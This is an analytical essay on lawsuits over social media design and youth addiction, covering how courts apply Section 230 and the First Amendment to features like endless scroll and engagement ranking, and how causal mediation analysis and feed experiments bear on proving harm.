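Some of the verdict's sharpest critics have no sympathy for the defendants. Masnick calls Meta "a terrible company" but worries about how the verdict will affect everyone else. He points out that a small forum for people with chronic illnesses makes a design choice when it emails members about replies, and that it could never afford a six-week trial. He also worries about encryption. In a separate case that ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta, New Mexico's attorney general used the company's decision to encrypt Messenger as evidence against it, because encryption hid crimes against children from the police. Newton shares the worry about encryption, although he disagrees with Masnick about endless scroll. Goldman adds that a redesign may help some victims but hurt communities that benefit from social media and weren't represented at the trial.

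In August 2026, Judge Nguyen dismissed Meta's appeal in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) for lack of jurisdiction. The court did not decide the merits of the Section 230 arguments, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agrees with Meta about when a company may appeal. It objects that a service with a valid Section 230 defense may now have to pay for a whole trial before an appeals court upholds that defense. EFF expects message boards and other small hosts to delete lawful posts to avoid that risk.

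The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, concedes more to the plaintiffs. In *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, it accepts the result in *Lemmon* and finds liability plausible when a company uses age checks that it knows do not work or makes deceptive claims about safety. It would require plaintiffs to name the design decision at fault, the danger the company should have foreseen and the step that would have prevented it, and then to show that the failure caused the injury. Negligence law already requires roughly this. R Street's more important condition is that the design must be harmful independently of the information it conveys.

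Most of these objections concern how liability would affect other people's speech, and they would stand even if autoplay did make K.G.M. ill. Courts could address many of them by limiting liability to features that a company can remove without changing which posts people see. Newton's examples are autoplay, Snapchat's Streaks and notifications after midnight. He concedes that changing a recommendation algorithm can alter content and design at once, and R Street is wary of liability for ranking for a similar reason. This limit would let plaintiffs sue over autoplay, but it would largely protect companies from suits over the engagement objective where it works by choosing posts.

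## Where courts divide design from content

Both sides in the social media cases rely on the Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned Snapchat's Speed Filter, a feature that printed the user's speed across a photo or video. Many users believed Snapchat would reward them for a picture taken at 100 miles an hour or more. In May 2017 a boy in a speeding car opened the filter, and minutes later the car ran off the road, killing him and the other boys in it. The parents of two of the boys sued Snap for negligent design. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit revived it.

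The judges used the test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Under that test, Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information. The parents' claim did not treat Snap as a publisher because it rested on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met that duty by withdrawing the filter, without removing or altering any user's pictures.

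EFF points out that, under the opinion, the parents could not have sued Snap for showing the boys other users' pictures of fast driving, even if those pictures had encouraged them to speed. The outcome of a suit over the crash could therefore depend on whether the parents blamed the filter or the pictures.

Few people would have used the filter if they couldn't send the result to their friends. The Ninth Circuit accepted that publishing is "a but-for cause of just about everything" Snap does, but held that this did not make Snap immune. If it did, a company whose whole business is showing users' posts could hardly ever be sued.

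Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, described two ways to read the decision. On the broad reading, Section 230 never applies to a claim of defective design. On the narrow reading, which he thought more likely, it still applies when the alleged defect causes harm through other people's content, as he expected would be true in most lawsuits. The social media cases are hard to classify because an endless feed is part of the product, as the filter was, but needs other people's posts to work.

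### Two judges and the same features

In the autumn of 2023, Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles and Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland ruled a month apart on very similar complaints. Both let part of the case go ahead, but they disagreed about which part.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Judge Gonzalez Rogers criticized both sides for an "all or nothing" approach, in which the companies said that Section 230 barred every claim and the plaintiffs said that it barred none. She instead asked of each alleged defect whether the company could fix it without changing what it published. Section 230 did not bar the claim over the lack of a tool for users to set their own time limits, because a company could add one and still show posts to everyone who wanted more. It did bar the claim over feeds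 that never end, because a company would have to publish less to fix them. In a footnote, she treated autoplay as equivalent to the endless feed.

This line is hard to apply consistently, even within her order. The order lists the lack of default time limits among the claims that Section 230 bars and, nine pages later, among the claims that survive.

Kuhl had an easier task because, under California procedure, a claim survives a request for dismissal if any of the allegations support it. She only had to find some theories that Section 230 did not reach, and she found several in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). Her test was whether the plaintiffs blamed a feature for harm that did not depend on which posts a child saw, and she thought they did for continuous scrolling, autoplay, notifications at night, photo filters and Snapchat's Streaks. In July 2024,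 she sorted more of the allegations in *Social Media Cases* (2024), after the companies asked her to strike them.

| Feature | Federal design claims (November 2023) | California negligence claims (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scroll | Barred by Section 230 | Allowed |
| Autoplay | Barred by Section 230 | Allowed |
| Notifications | Barred by Section 230 if about other users' posts or likes, and by the First Amendment if about the company's own awards | Allowed |
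| Recommendation algorithms | Barred by Section 230 | Barred for recommending dangerous videos |
| Photo filters | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weak age checks | Allowed | Barred, but usable as background |
| Suggesting adult strangers as friends | Barred by Section 230 | Allowed |

"Allowed" means only that the plaintiffs could try to prove the claim. The two judges agree about filters and mostly agree about recommendation algorithms, but they disagree about everything else in the table.

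Much of the disagreement is about the amount of content published. Gonzalez Rogers treats a change that makes a company publish fewer posts as a change to publishing. Kuhl wrote that holding the companies responsible for addictive features is acceptable "even if less content is delivered as a result". She relied partly on Section 230's stated policy of giving users more control over the information they receive, reasoning that a child who can't stop scrolling has lost that control.

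Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning is persuasive for a feed that stops after 50 posts, but less so for a "next page" button, which would leave every post available to anyone willing to tap. The weakness in Kuhl's approach is that it relied on a claim nobody had yet proved, that endless scroll harms children whatever they are watching. She could assume this in 2023 because a judge at that stage of a case accepts what the complaint alleges.

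The rows on age checks and friend suggestions look odd because the California court is stricter in one and more lenient in the other. On age checks, Kuhl had to follow *Doe II v. MySpace* (2009), in which a California appeals court rejected a suit by girls assaulted by men they had met on the site. The girls had argued that MySpace should have verified ages. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow that decision, and she reasoned that a company that learns a user is 11 could tell the child's parents without altering any post.

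On friend suggestions, Gonzalez Rogers held that a user's profile is third-party content and that recommending it is publishing. Kuhl thought the companies had added their own message by presenting a stranger as a "friend" or as someone the child "might know". She also noted that the child had not searched for anyone.

In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, Goldman (2024) wrote that he vigorously disagreed with both judges' 2023 rulings and wondered whether they would survive an appeal.

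### How the ranking algorithm fared

Recommendation algorithms are the feature closest to the engagement objective, and the federal plaintiffs tried to separate them from content. They argued that TikTok's system relies mainly on data such as how long a user stays with a video. It therefore picks the videos that will hold her longest, which may not be the ones that interest her most. The plaintiffs concluded that the system's purpose was to increase use, not to curate information. They called this "attention farming" and said they did not want to change any content.

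Gonzalez Rogers replied that this framing made no difference. She wrote that nothing in Section 230 limits its protection to companies that publish in order to inform people, and that if it did, any website that makes money by keeping users interested would lose it. Whatever the companies intended, she reasoned, they carried it out through "conduct that is identical to publishing". The plaintiffs also had not identified a way to fix the algorithm without changing which posts it showed to whom.

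This is the most important holding on the optimization objective. Even if a plaintiff proved from internal emails that engineers tuned a feed purely for watch time, her design claim over the ranking would still fail in that court, because the conduct at issue would be choosing posts, whatever the motive.

Kuhl's rulings reach a similar result through different reasoning. In 2023 she accepted the negligence claim partly because she read it as not challenging "algorithms that decide what content to publish". In 2024 the plaintiffs did object to recommendations, including TikTok's promotion of "challenge" videos that urged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out or to take large doses of Benadryl. Kuhl struck those allegations because she had to follow *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), a case about scam videos in which a California appeals court held that recommending a video is a way of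 helping others communicate.

She plainly had doubts about the rule. She praised the "very thoughtful opinions" of federal appeals judges who think a company does more than publish when it recommends a post nobody asked for. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide that question in *Gonzalez v. Google* but resolved the case in 2023 without answering it.

California courts may still allow some claims based on the objective. *Wozniak* and the challenge-video claims both concerned recommendations of identifiable bad content. A plaintiff who says the system chose whatever kept her online, harmful or not, makes a somewhat different claim, although any remedy would still change the posts she sees. An engagement objective can also set the timing of notifications without choosing posts, as when a company's software learns that a girl responds to her phone at 1 a.m. and sends one then. Kuhl has let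 plaintiffs sue over notifications at night.

In federal court, plaintiffs can get around the bar by claiming failure to warn. Gonzalez Rogers let that claim proceed for all the alleged defects, including those she had barred as design claims. The companies had not argued that Section 230 applied to it. In 2024 she confirmed that the companies could be liable for not warning of known addiction risks from any feature or from the platform's overall construction. A federal jury could therefore hear that Meta ranked posts for engagement and knew the danger. But the jury would be deciding what difference a warning would have made, rather than the effect of a different ranking objective.

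### Harm that passes through content

With K.G.M.'s case close to trial, the companies asked Kuhl, of the Los Angeles Superior Court, to decide it without a jury. Meta argued that endless scroll had only led K.G.M. to watch content, so any harm must have come from the content. Kuhl refused on November 5, 2025, reasoning that a company can still be liable for a feature that "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful".

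Suppose a girl would stay well on 20 minutes of dieting videos a day, but falls ill because an endless feed keeps her watching for three hours. Both the videos and the feed are then but-for causes of her illness.

Meta in effect argues that it is immune whenever the videos are a but-for cause of the harm. Kuhl answered by citing *Lee v. Amazon* (2022), a case about warnings for products containing mercury that other sellers listed on Amazon, in which a California appeals court said that courts have repeatedly rejected a but-for test for immunity. Meta therefore cannot end the case just by pointing out that the plaintiff was watching videos. She must still prove that the feature was a substantial factor in her illness, and Meta may still try to show that she would have become ill without it.

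This seems right as a matter of causation, and it follows from *Lemmon*. It also turns much of the Section 230 defense into a question of fact. Kuhl said that the cause of K.G.M.'s harms was a disputed question for the jury, and that Meta was free to argue to the jury that content was to blame. A company that thinks the statute protects it from being tried at all would still have to go to trial to make that argument.

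Kuhl relied on modest evidence. K.G.M. had testified that endless scroll harmed her, and Meta had not objected. That testimony is enough to show a dispute, which was all Kuhl had to find, but K.G.M. couldn't observe what her life would have been like using Instagram without endless scroll. Kuhl also had expert testimony, which she had already ruled admissible, on what such features can do.

Meta had asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Kuhl declined because California law at that stage lets a judge dispose only of a whole claim, not of single issues within it. Gonzalez Rogers's method produces a list of features a plaintiff may blame, while Kuhl's order sent K.G.M.'s negligence claim to the jury with several features bundled together.

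### The entanglement argument

In the federal proceeding, the companies used the list of barred features to attack the school districts' proof of causation. The districts' lawyers call this the "entanglement" argument and answer it in the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, filed in November 2025. By their account, the companies argue that the claims fail unless the districts can separate the harm caused by features they may sue over from the harm caused by posts, other users' misconduct and the features the judge has barred.

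On Section 230, the parties disagree about *Lemmon*, where the court called the duty to design a safe product "fully independent" of Snap's role as a publisher. The companies read this as requiring a harm that is independent of content. The districts reply that the phrase describes the duty, not what caused the harm. The districts have the stronger argument. Snap's filter was made for pictures that users sent to each other, so under the companies' reading the parents in *Lemmon* should have lost.

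Later Ninth Circuit decisions mostly support the districts too. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent advertisements, the court said a company is not immune merely because a claim stems from third-party content. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), it allowed a claim that Twitter's tool for reporting child sexual abuse material was defective. The tool would have no purpose without such material, but the court allowed the claim because Twitter could repair the tool without monitoring or removing anything. Kuhl had barred a similar claim in 2024, and Gonzalez Rogers had allowed one. The companies' best recent precedent is probably *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which the court rejected a suit over a dating app that had let a minor communicate with abusive adults. The districts argue that *Grindr* is different because the communication itself was the harm.

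The districts' argument about proof is weaker. They are right that other contributing causes do not excuse a wrongdoer under tort law, and that a jury may roughly estimate each cause's share. But the jury needs evidence to base that estimate on. Suppose Instagram as a whole adds 100 hours a month to a school's counseling work. A study comparing users with non-users might detect all 100 hours, but it would not show how many of them better parental controls would have prevented. If better controls would have prevented five, the design claim over parental controls covers only those five hours.

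The districts' best answer is the warning claim. If Meta should have warned about the platform as a whole, the districts do not need to divide the harm among its features, though they still have to show what a warning would have prevented. Their other argument, that school districts never viewed any content, is true but doesn't help much, since their students did.

Entanglement is a bigger problem in Oakland than in Los Angeles because Gonzalez Rogers barred claims based on the features that seem most likely to affect how long children stay online. A plaintiff has to measure the effects of the remaining features more precisely as a judge removes more features from a design claim.

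### Feeds that respond only to behavior

The question of ranking also arises under the First Amendment. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) arose from laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing or demoting certain posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

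The majority treated a feed curated under a platform's own content standards as expression, but did not address algorithms that respond only to user behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

*Moody* covers a company that demotes posts praising starvation in a 14-year-old's feed because it disapproves of them, but leaves open whether the same protection applies if the company ranks every post by how long she will probably watch it. Instagram's feed does some of both, so a court would have to decide, without a test from the Supreme Court, whether a few content rules make the whole ranking expressive or whether it can treat the engagement score separately.

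In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit left most of California's law on addictive feeds in place, largely because it thought that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform's algorithm. But it blocked a rule against showing like counts by default, which it saw as regulating the content of the platform's speech.

Snap cited that decision to Kuhl in K.G.M.'s case. She answered that the plaintiffs were not basing liability on the display of likes, only on notifications that allegedly manipulated how long they stayed. That is narrower than the California plaintiffs' original complaint, which emphasized likes and other signs of approval. She also rejected Meta's use of *Moody*. In her view, endless scroll is nothing like choosing what goes into a compilation, so she did not need to decide what *Moody* means for ranking. In 2023 she had compared design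 features to the paper in a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, as opposed to the sonnets. The comparison suits endless scroll fairly well, but ranking looks more like choosing the sonnets, which is an editor's job.

Evidence that a feed ranks purely for engagement could weaken the company's claim under *Moody* that it is speaking. The same evidence is irrelevant under Gonzalez Rogers's reading of Section 230, which treats selecting posts as publishing whatever the reason. A plaintiff who bases a design claim on the objective has to defeat both the First Amendment and Section 230 defenses, so winning the question *Moody* left open would not be enough.

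Some judges reason that if ranking is the company's own expression, perhaps it isn't information provided by "another", and Section 230 should not cover it. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned this way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a child's death.

### The split among appeals courts

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* in February 2025. A white supremacist had murdered the plaintiff's father, a pastor, in his Charleston church in 2015. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the killer by favoring inflammatory posts because they keep people engaged. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims, treating the ranking of posts as an editorial decision. The school districts' lawyers say that the case was about spreading "improper content" and so has no bearing on theirs. That distinction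 works for autoplay but works poorly for the engagement objective, because M.P. blamed the same objective.

On April 10, 2026, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled unanimously that the attorney general's suit against Meta over Instagram could proceed. It was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars claims that a company knowingly addicted young users, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). Mealey's, a legal news service, reported that the court attributed the alleged harm to Meta's design of the platform, not to the information published there.

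The disagreement with the Oakland court was already visible in 2024, when Gonzalez Rogers applied her 2023 analysis to a group of states' claims against Meta and the Massachusetts trial judge let that state's suit go forward. EPIC's *Design-Based Lawsuits Against Platform Companies Reveal Fault Lines* contrasted the two courts' readings of Section 230. The high court's decision soon affected the state's case against TikTok. In May 2026, Massachusetts trial judge Peter Krupp found that the claims in that case concerned similar features and refused TikTok immunity, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts' Addiction Claims* (2026).

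Goldman says in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts decision severely limits or perhaps eliminates the statute in that state. "Eliminates" seems overstated, since a claim that Meta should have removed a particular post would still treat the company as a publisher. But he has a point about ranking. If a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 by attributing the harm to the platform's design, a judge needs a reason not to count the choice of posts as design, and the Massachusetts approach provides a weaker one than Gonzalez Rogers's list does.

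The ruling also did not decide whether Instagram made anyone ill. *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the ruling as removing one of Meta's defenses.

These courts are all interpreting the same federal statute, and only the U.S. Supreme Court can bind them all. State courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of Section 230, and the appeals from the K.G.M. verdict go through the California courts. Even a clear ruling in those appeals could therefore leave the state court in Los Angeles and the federal court in Oakland applying different rules to the same feed.

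## Measuring an objective's effect apart from content

Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred design claims over ranking partly because the plaintiffs could not say how to change the ranking without changing which posts people saw. Researchers who study how ranking affects people face the same difficulty and treat it as a problem of causal inference. They call the posts a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect.

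A cause is still a cause when its effect passes through a mediator. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* splits smoking's effect on strokes into a part that goes through widened venules (very small veins) and a part that does not. If the whole effect went through the venules, smoking would still cause strokes. The comparison slightly favors the plaintiffs, because content, unlike a smoker's veins, is someone else's protected speech. That difference affects who should pay for a harm, but not what caused it.

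### Total and direct effects

The total effect of an engagement objective is the difference it makes to the injury rate through all its consequences, including the change in posts. To measure it, researchers would randomly assign similar users to an engagement-ranked feed or a comparison feed and count the injuries in each group. They have to specify the comparison feed, because each alternative would give a different total effect. Chronological order is the usual choice because it is simple. EPIC's preferred alternatives, relevance and users' stated preferences, might be safer or more dangerous than chronological order.

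The direct effect is the part of the difference that remains when researchers hold the content fixed. Let Y(a, m) be the injury rate with ranking a and content m, and let M(a) be the content that ranking a selects. With 1 for engagement ranking and 0 for chronological order:

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

In the first line, the content changes along with the ranking, while in the second, both feeds have the same content, m. Statisticians call the second quantity the controlled direct effect, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives its formula in nearly this form.

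The direct effect of ranking depends heavily on what counts as "content". If m is the exact list of posts in order, the direct effect is zero by definition, since two feeds with the same posts in the same order are the same feed. This is close to Meta's legal argument. If m is only the number of harmful posts, there may well be a direct effect. For example, a girl who never sees a dieting video can still lose three hours of sleep to cooking videos that the ranking model picked because she would keep watching them.

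Two honest experts could therefore study the same users and report quite different direct effects. Defining the mediator as harmful posts seems more useful in court than defining it as all posts. Judge Kuhl asked whether a feature does harm that does not depend on which posts a child saw, and the broader definition decides the answer for ranking before the expert collects any data.

### A worked example

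Suppose a platform randomly assigns teenagers to four versions of its app for a year, and doctors then count how many in each group have become ill. Two versions rank posts for engagement and two show them in chronological order. In one version of each kind, moderators first remove harmful posts, such as those praising starvation.

| Ranking | Harmful posts removed | Full pool of posts |
|---|---|---|
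| Chronological order | 6% | 7% |
| Engagement ranking | 9% | 12% |

The injury rate rises from 6 percent with chronological order and no harmful posts to 12 percent with engagement ranking and harmful posts. Switching to engagement ranking without the harmful posts raises the rate from 6 to 9 percent, so the objective alone accounts for three of the six added points. Leaving the harmful posts in chronological order raises it from 6 to 7 percent, so the content alone accounts for one. Together, these separate effects would bring the rate to 10 percent, so the remaining two points come from combining the objective and the content.

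Among 100 users of the most dangerous version, 12 are ill. If the company had used chronological order and kept every post, seven would be ill, so five are ill because of the objective. If it had kept the ranking and removed the harmful posts, nine would be ill, so three are ill because of the content. These add up to eight, although only six of the illnesses are in dispute, because the total counts two people twice. For those two people, the objective and the content are each a but-for cause.

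This count assumes that neither the ranking nor the harmful posts protect anyone, and that neither would make anyone ill on its own. These assumptions will not hold for all real users. A feed that keeps one lonely teenager awake might put another in touch with friends, and the table shows only the net result.

Even these figures would not prove specific causation for an individual plaintiff, because only five of the 12 injured users (42 percent) would have stayed well if they had been shown content in chronological order.

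### Who answers for the harm that needs both

If the company chose the ranking negligently, ordinary tort law makes it liable for the injuries to these two users as well as to the three whom the objective injured by itself. Section 230 complicates this because the two users' injuries could have happened in different ways, which a court cannot distinguish using the four rates.

Suppose teenagers see 10 harmful posts a week in a chronological feed and 30 in an engagement-ranked feed, and each harmful post per week adds a tenth of a point to the injury rate in either feed. Harmful posts then add one point in the chronological feed and three in the ranked feed, as in the table, and the ranking causes the two-point difference by showing more of them.

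Suppose instead that both feeds show 10 harmful posts a week, but each post does three times as much damage to a girl the engagement-ranked feed has kept up past midnight. The table would be the same, but this time the ranking would have caused the extra damage by making her more vulnerable to posts she would have seen anyway.

Statisticians call the two extra points a pure indirect effect when the ranking only adds harmful posts, and a reference interaction when it makes the same posts more damaging. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, discuss a mixture of the two, in which the cause brings about the mediator and also interacts with it. On a platform, the ranking would both add harmful posts and make them more harmful. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points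 out that older methods of mediation analysis assume that cause and mediator do not interact. An expert who used one of these methods here could easily divide the two points incorrectly.

The distinction matters in court. A ranking that adds harmful posts resembles the "challenge" video allegations that Kuhl struck. A feed that wears a girl down until ordinary exposure hurts her is closer to the theory that Kuhl sent to the jury, though that theory concerned endless scroll, not ranking. Gonzalez Rogers would probably bar a design claim against the ranking in both situations. Where Section 230 excuses the company, it does so even though the ranking is a but-for cause of both illnesses.

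An expert would need a record of what each user saw to tell the two situations apart, and the companies hold those records. By the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm), the expert would also need about 540 users in each group to detect the objective's five-point effect in the full pool. Detecting the two points that occur only when both causes are present would take about 6,000 users in each of the four groups, or 24,000 in all.

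No field experiment on ranking has used this design with illness as the outcome. In *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) registered a laboratory experiment on how users interact with content and how it affects their well-being. Researchers can control what people see much better in a laboratory than on a live platform, but a laboratory is a poor place to observe an illness that takes months to develop.

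### Early studies of chronological feeds

Most researchers have changed only the ranking of posts, not the supply. The largest early study was on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who kept the default algorithm with users who saw the newest posts first, over three months. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), puts the number of volunteers at around 40,000.

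People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, which supports the plaintiffs' claim that ranking drives use. The content results help the plaintiffs less, because they count against treating chronological order as a harmless baseline. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook, but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

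Guess and colleagues asked about an election and found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A defense lawyer could fairly cite the study to show that a large change in ranking may not change people's attitudes, but the study is not evidence about depression or eating disorders.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked more closely at the mediator. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adult Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which timeline each came from.

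The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small. Tweets from the engagement timeline expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 SD. They also made readers feel angrier, by 0.27 SD, and slightly more anxious (0.12 SD) and sad (0.09 SD), but happier as well, by 0.12 SD. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD.

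The team then reranked the same roughly 20 tweets for each user by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them, so only the objective changed. Compared with the engagement timeline, the new top ten contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and made readers happier. This is among the clearest demonstrations available that an objective changes what people see and how they feel while reading it. It still falls well short of showing injury, because Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and nobody used any of the three timelines over a longer period.

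### Trials that measured well-being

Three more recent trials changed people's feeds for weeks or months and asked how they were doing. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (2025), Masciantonio and Gugushvili studied people in the European Union who turned off TikTok's personalization. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to apply five alternative rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit.

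| Trial | Participants | Length | Effect on use | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 US users of X, average age about 50 | About 7 weeks in 2023 | Engagement up 0.14 SD when the algorithm came on; down 0.06 SD, not significant, when it went off | Not significant: 0.03 SD worse when the algorithm came on, 0.01 SD worse when it went off |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 TikTok users in the EU | 2 weeks | Problematic use fell | No measurable effect on mental health |
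| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 US adults | Up to 6 months in 2024–25 | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | −0.003 SD, not significant |

None of the three trials found that changing the ranking improved anyone's well-being. The companies can fairly cite this in their defense, but its weight depends on how much each trial changed the ranking and how small an effect it could have detected.

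The TikTok trial is the closest to the plaintiffs' theory. Problematic use, which is close in meaning to what they call compulsive use, fell when the feed stopped adapting to the user. The design was reasonably strong, with a comparison group that used TikTok as normal and measurements before and after, according to the 2025 conference program of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The result supports the plaintiffs' claim that the feed causes compulsive use, but the trial found no effect at the next step, from compulsive use to illness. Two weeks is a short time for depression to lift, so the missing effect is only weak evidence against them. The same researchers' survey of 500 Americans also somewhat favors the companies, since people who felt that the algorithm responded to them tended to report better moods.

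The trial on X lasted longer, but its well-being result is less precise than the sample of 4,965 suggests. Only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the effect of turning the algorithm on could be measured only in them. Given the margin of error implied by the reported figures, that effect could range from a slight benefit to a harm of about 0.1 standard deviations. The average participant was also about three times as old as the teenagers in the lawsuits.

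Stray and colleagues have the most precise result. They measured well-being with the WHO-5, a five-item questionnaire on how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their lives. The margin of error runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect, though not a large effect on a few people.

The five rankings also made only limited changes to the feed. Three inserted posts or replaced political ones, so they changed the content as well as its order. The other two, which 2,712 people used, only reordered posts and comments, promoting compassionate or curious ones and, in one version, demoting insults and outrage. Their combined effect on well-being was −0.001 SD. But the extension worked on a batch of at most about 50 posts that the platform had already picked for that user. The platform's objective, whatever it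 was, still determined which posts got into the batch, and the researchers changed only the last step.

The dose was also small. Participants averaged less than nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browser where the extension ran, and their phone feeds did not change. A teenager who spends hours a day on TikTok has a very different exposure. The trial does show that modest reordering on a desktop computer has no noticeable effect on the average adult's well-being, so people should be cautious about claims that a gentler ranking would quickly make everyone feel better.

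More surprisingly, it found that people on X spent more time when the researchers reordered their feeds, including 0.48 minutes a day more under the ranking that demoted insults and outrage. On Facebook and Reddit, the alternative rankings reduced time spent, as any other ranking would if the platforms ranked perfectly for it. A company therefore cannot assume that a less hostile feed would drive users away. The X result is also a problem for plaintiffs, because it shows that a feed can become more civil and keep people on longer.

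No trial in the table reports results for minors. Stray et al. and Milli et al. studied only adults. An expert who applies any of these findings to a 13-year-old has to argue that adolescents respond the same way, or explain why they would respond more strongly.

### Trials that measured use or attitudes

Other experiments help plaintiffs prove the earlier steps in their causal chain. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalized one, and sent in screenshots of their usage data. With the less personalized feed, they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it, and reported better self-regulation but less enjoyment.

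Each side can use part of that result. Better self-regulation fits the plaintiffs' claim that personalization keeps people watching longer than they want to, while the loss of enjoyment fits the companies' claim that people watch because they like what they see. Both claims may well be true of the same person. The study had no control group, so some of the drop could have come from filling in daily surveys about TikTok for two weeks.

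*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid one group to turn personalization off. That group used Douyin less even after the four weeks were over, reported working or studying more efficiently, and came to think worse of the app. The persistence is interesting, because a person who had merely been denied something enjoyable might be expected to go back to it. (A separate group that stopped using Douyin altogether reported worse mental health, which nobody seems to have expected.)

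In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find hostile partisan posts in the X feeds of 1,256 people, and moved those posts up or down for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. This shifted how warmly people felt toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. So a change in ranking alone can alter what someone feels within days, at least about politics. But the researchers chose which posts to move based on their content, so the experiment shows the effect of content that ranking delivers. That is the part of the harm for which Section 230 is most likely to protect platforms from liability.

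### Why the content does not stay fixed

Researchers can keep the pool of posts the same on the first day of an experiment, but this is much harder afterwards because a recommendation system learns from whatever people watch.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to discourage late-night use by recording celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

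Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders revealed that interest, and the system then recommended more celebrity content of other kinds. The experiment measured use, not well-being, so it does not show whether anyone slept worse. It does show a problem for causal inference, because changing the content altered later rankings, which altered the content again. In the invented table, a platform that removed posts praising starvation would also remove everything the ranking model had learned from them. The 9 percent version would then differ from the 12 percent version in its ranking as well as in its posts.

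A ranking algorithm can also affect what users see after it is turned off, because they keep following the accounts they found through it. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, more of them began to follow conservative activists, whom the algorithm had promoted. Their chronological feeds then contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

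That finding weakens every experiment that measures an engagement objective by switching it off. A user who moves to chronological order after years on an algorithmic feed still sees posts from accounts the algorithm introduced her to. The legal test instead compares her life with the one she would have had if the company had never ranked for engagement. Switching the algorithm on for people who have lived without it comes closer to that comparison, but few young users have.

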